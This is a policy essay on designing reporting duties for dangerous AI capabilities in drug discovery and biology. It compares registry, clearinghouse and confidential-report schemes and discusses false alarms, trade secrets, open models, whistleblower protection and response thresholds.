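1. Academic researchers test a new version of the tool before its release. They find that it could speed up the development of biological weapons.
2. They tell the developer, which has to tell the coordinator. If it fails to, the researchers can go to the coordinator themselves.
3. The coordinator sends the report to a working group on biological threats, led by the health or defence department.
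4. The group confirms the finding in a government laboratory and assesses the danger.
5. Officials may ask the developer to restrict access. Agencies and DNA suppliers improve their screening, and vaccine researchers may put the tool to good use.

For chemical weapons, O'Brien and colleagues tentatively suggest that the Department of Homeland Security lead the group. They estimate that the coordinator would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report.

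A warning about a dangerous capability helps only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security and Public Safety* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) therefore focuses on reporting capabilities, since incidents can be reported only after they happen. It proposes compulsory reporting for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and voluntary reporting for everyone else.

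The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill introduced in June 2026, would adopt part of this approach. The Commerce Department would choose which models to cover. Their developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days of discovering them, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Commerce would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones. Congress can hold officials to account but cannot improve a screening test within a week, so Commerce would also need a way to notify the people who can.

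### Confidential reports with different readers

The third design, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, is based on who may read which information. Noam Kolt and colleagues divide a developer's information into three parts.

| Information | Example from biology | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | A list of all biology-related training data | Government only |
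| Risks and harms | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |
| Safeguards | How the developer checks customers who want hazardous functions | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |

Only developers who contribute reports would receive other developers' information. Competitors might get reports with the developer's name removed, while trusted officials would see the name. If the scheme were voluntary, developers could pay a deposit when they joined and get it back gradually as they reported in good faith. If the law required reporting, the government could protect developers from liability for what they disclosed and punish false reports.

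Sharing on these terms might appeal to drug companies, which would get little else from a reporting duty. A small firm would benefit from hearing that someone had asked three other firms for help with a poison. But it might find a deposit harder to afford than a large AI company would.

Kolt and colleagues concede that the three kinds of information overlap, because a description of a safeguard can also reveal how a model works. In chemistry the overlap may be almost complete. A filter that stops a model from proposing nerve agents has to recognise them, so a detailed description of the filter could help someone find a nerve agent. Other companies should probably learn only that a safeguard exists and how well it performs.

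### Three imaginary developers

The first developer is a ten-person firm that designs small molecules with its own model, which nobody outside the firm uses. The second is a large drug company that licenses a frontier model, trains it further on its own research and connects it to toxicity predictors and a synthesis planner. The third is a university group about to publish a protein-design model that it trained with 2 × 10^23 operations. The table shows what each would have to do if a government adopted the three designs unchanged.

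| Developer | Registry | Clearinghouse | Confidential reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical design firm | Nothing | Nothing, but may report | Outside the scheme |
| Large drug company | Check that the frontier model is registered | Probably nothing, but may report | Unclear, since another company built the model |
| University group | Register before release | Nothing, but may report | Probably outside the scheme |

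A one-page yearly form might be enough for the chemical design firm. The firm would state whether the model predicts toxicity in people, whether users can change what it rewards, who has access to it and which contractor makes the molecules, all of which it already knows. It would also have one day to report any request for help with a weapon, as sellers of explosives precursors do. If it came across something like the MegaSyn result, it could tell the coordinator without waiting for the yearly form.

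The large drug company is a harder case because no single organisation sees the whole system. The AI developer has tested the original model but may not know which tools the drug company has connected to it, and the drug company may never have tested the combination for misuse. Each should report its own part under the same registration number so that officials can combine the two reports.

A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would make this easier. Its definition of a frontier model includes a "system combining multiple artificial intelligence models" that is, or could become, highly capable at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The drug company's system might well qualify even if none of its specialist tools did alone.

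Timing matters most for the university group. A report made after the group publishes the model can help suppliers prepare but cannot limit who has a copy. The group would need to report before release and then wait for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, while the authority decided whether to test the model. After release, it could not keep its entry up to date for long, because other people would adapt the model without telling anyone. A fine linked to turnover could also be out of proportion to the group's budget, since the university's income may be thousands of times larger.

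### What false alarms would cost

Suppose that developers report 5,000 projects a year and that five are dangerous. Reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. They would flag

0.90 × 5 = 4.5 dangerous projects

0.05 × 4,995 ≈ 250 harmless projects

With these invented figures, only about one flagged project in 57 would be dangerous. Nobody knows the real figures, but the problem would arise with almost any plausible ones. When dangerous work is very rare, even careful reviewers will mostly flag harmless work.

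If a specialist needed three days to investigate each flagged project, the 254 or so cases would take about three and a half working years. The companies would lose time too, and some might have to delay work on a useful medicine. Reading the 5,000 reports in the first place would cost 40 million dollars at the clearinghouse's lowest estimate of 8,000 dollars each, although a one-page form should be much cheaper to read than a report on a dangerous capability.

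A second review of the flagged projects by different specialists would shorten the list. If they had the same error rates as the first reviewers but made unrelated mistakes, about four dangerous projects and 12 harmless ones would remain, few enough for officials to visit them all. However, the two reviews together would miss about one of the five dangerous projects.

A narrower trigger would save more work. If a few factual questions reduced the 5,000 projects to 500 without excluding a dangerous one, the first review would flag only about 25 harmless projects. But if the questions excluded a dangerous project, no later review could find it.

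Penalties also affect how many reports developers file. Under the House bill, a developer who failed to report could face a penalty of up to 2 million dollars per violation, with each further day counted separately, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. A cautious lawyer would advise reporting everything. O'Brien and colleagues expected vague definitions to cause the same over-reporting, citing the American CyberTipline, which receives companies' reports of child sexual abuse material and has had trouble managing them. Drug companies should face heavy fines only for hiding facts that the form clearly requires.

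### Small firms and trade secrets

In 2024, the Commerce Department estimated that reporting would take each company roughly 333 hours a year. In a ten-person firm, that would occupy one employee for about two months. Kraprayoon and colleagues respond to concerns about burden by noting that only a few large companies would have to report under their proposal, but a rule for the whole drug industry could not rely on that answer.

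Exempting small firms would be simple, but the exemption would probably cover companies like the one that built MegaSyn. A better option is to follow McKernon and colleagues' principle of asking developers only for information they already have. Firms whose answers raised no concern would be finished for the year, and the rest would receive the longer questions.

Trade secrets are harder to handle because the three designs differ on what to report. O'Brien and colleagues would exclude model architecture, training data and training methods, since a competitor or thief could use them. McKernon and colleagues want a general description of the architecture and the data. Kolt and colleagues would give governments a full list of biology-related data.

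In drug discovery, a reporting rule should cover the kind of data a model was trained on, because this shows whether the model has learned what poisons people. But an authority can ask whether the training data included measurements of human toxicity without asking for the measurements. It doesn't need to know which disease a company is working on or which molecules it hopes to patent. A law could also exempt the answers from public-records requests, as the House bill would.

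### A database worth stealing

Thieves would want reports on dangerous models, just as they would have wanted the answers to Commerce's 2024 questions. Good security reduces this risk but cannot remove it, so the best protection is to collect less. A company could report how often its model designs working toxins without including any of the designs. It would keep the details on its own computers, and officials would visit the company to see them if they had a reason.

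Dividing the information among agencies also limits what one theft can reveal. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending cyber security reports and biological reports to different specialist agencies. O'Brien and colleagues prefer a single point of entry, partly because someone who has just found a dangerous capability may not know whom to tell. Both ideas can work together if the central office keeps only a short notice and passes the full report to the specialists.

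### Open models and developers abroad

Biologists publish many of their models so that others can check and improve them. A waiting period before release would slow this down, and an academic group might abandon a useful model to avoid the paperwork. A compulsory wait is a restriction even if the group only has to report the model, not get permission to release it. The wait is easier to justify if it applies only to models with certain hazardous data or capabilities, and if the group may publish when the authority misses its deadline.

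Developers can offer structured access to a model, for example through an online interface, instead of publishing it in full. Moulange and colleagues include both structured access and vulnerability reporting among seven measures they consider especially promising for biological design tools. But a reporting duty that applied only to developers who control access would reward them for giving up that control. Developers who publish a model should therefore have to report at least as much as those who sell access to one.

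A national reporting law would mostly be unable to reach foreign developers. It could require domestic companies to use only registered models, which would put pressure on foreign firms that want their business to register. That requirement would not affect a foreign university that gives its model away, or a person who downloads it. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes that no single measure can close the gaps that open models create.

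Officials can still learn about these models from published research. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has recommended that Britain's AI Safety Institute regularly review the scientific literature on biological tools and consult experts. This requires nothing from developers and covers research published in any country. The compulsory questions could then focus on private models.

### Who should read the reports

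Kolt and colleagues say that a recipient of reports needs security, technical knowledge, the legal power and resources to respond, and independence. Few agencies have all four. O'Brien and colleagues considered several American candidates for the role.

| Candidate | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Already received AI reports under the 2023 order |
| AI Safety Institute, inside NIST | Knows AI, and is not a regulator, so companies may speak more freely |
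| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Experienced in sharing warnings with companies |
| An office in the Department of Energy | Has access to secure laboratories and experts |

The Bureau of Industry and Security already handles American companies' declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is another advantage for chemistry that the table omits. But it also enforces export controls, so a company might worry that an honest report would lead to an investigation of its shipments. NIST would seem less threatening but could not issue orders. A sensible division would have NIST receive the reports and test the models, and leave enforcement to the bureau. The Senate bill would also give NIST a role, by creating an AI risk board inside it within 90 days of becoming law.

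Before the reporting duty begins, the office that receives the reports must have staff to read them. Otherwise companies will file reports that nobody reads, and the government will have evidence of a danger without knowing it. The law could start with the models most likely to be hazardous and add others only when the office has cleared its backlog. It could also require the office to publish how many reports it has received and how long it takes to answer them.

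Other governments are building the necessary expertise. In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab is meant to use AI to strengthen the country's defences against biological threats. Its scientists might be able to advise on reports about protein models, but reports from a chemical design firm would need a reviewer who understands nerve agents.

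### Checking the answers

An authority could begin by auditing a random sample of forms, including those that report nothing unusual. For a chemical design model, an inspector might watch the company run a set of harmless test problems and check the log of changes to the model's scoring. If the company had deleted the log, the inspector would have reason to look further.

Information from other companies would provide a better check. In *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, Daniel Irowa-Omoregie and Jake Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) point out that one company may supply a model, another the biological material and a third the experiment. Each knows something that the others don't, so an authority that received a short report from each could compare their accounts.

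Kolt and colleagues share the concern, raised earlier about if-then rules, that a duty to disclose test results may discourage companies from testing thoroughly. Protecting companies from liability for the act of reporting would reduce this risk. The protection should not extend to the conduct being reported, because a company could then escape responsibility for carelessness by reporting it.

Checks should cover carelessness as well as bad intentions. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and staff at poorly funded laboratories that lack safety procedures. Such a laboratory may answer every question honestly and still have an accident. On the reporting form, regulators could ask who is responsible for safety when the company makes or orders what its model designs.

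### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has hidden something. In 2024 O'Brien and colleagues found that people who worked for AI companies or tested their models under contract had no whistleblower protection in the United States, and that many had signed nondisclosure agreements. California has since protected frontier developers' employees who report dangers. A sector rule would need to give similar protection to chemists at small drug firms and to the contractors who make the firms' molecules.

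The law could override secrecy agreements for reports to the authority but leave them in force for disclosures to newspapers or competitors. It could also forbid employers to punish people who had reasonable grounds for a report that turned out to be wrong. In a ten-person firm, an anonymous report may not stay anonymous, because only one or two people could have written it. Compensation for anyone who loses their job over a report would help them more than a promise of anonymity.

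O'Brien and colleagues want AI specialists to receive these reports, because the staff of an ordinary government hotline might not recognise a serious one. For drug discovery, the team should also include a chemist and a biologist. It should tell callers plainly not to make a substance as proof, because doing so could be dangerous and might be a crime. A worried employee needs to explain what the model did and where the records are, and the authority can then investigate.

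### What should happen after a report

Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, gives an example of agreeing in advance when to act. In 2023, H5N1 bird flu infected a man in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi advised waiting because his team had already agreed to act on sustained spread between people, and local hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases.

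He wants similar agreements for AI and biology. One signal he proposes is evidence that a person without advanced training has used AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert. Another is an order for a dangerous AI-generated sequence. In his view, the accord between the White House and AI companies lacks such signals and largely leaves the companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

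A rule for drug discovery could set out its responses in the same way. The deadlines in this example are only illustrations.

| What the authority learns | What it does |
|---|---|
| A company uses an ordinary chemical design model | Files the form and audits a random sample |
| A private model has a dangerous capability | Tests it within 14 days, while the company limits access |
| A model awaiting open release has a dangerous capability | Tests it within 30 days, while the developer delays release |
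| AI-designed sequences can get past DNA screening | Warns NIST and the screening services the same day |
| Someone has asked a company for help with a weapon | Tells the police the same day |

The second and third responses would need a law letting the authority briefly restrict a model. None of the three published designs includes that power. Kraprayoon and colleagues stress that their plan places no restrictions on how companies operate, which makes it easier to accept but leaves officials dependent on cooperation. A compromise would allow a 30-day delay and require court approval for a longer one.

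The last row may be the most urgent. Irowa-Omoregie and Jordan mention a case that British Columbia brought in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI failed to tell the police about threats on its platform before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. Companies that fear such cases may start sending the police every alarming message. With a clear legal test, such as a direct request to make a weapon or repeated attempts to hide a customer's identity, they would know whether they need to call.

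The authority should also reply to the developer. A firm that reported an odd result would learn whether it mattered, and a university group would know when it could publish. Without a reply, both would have less reason to take their next report seriously.
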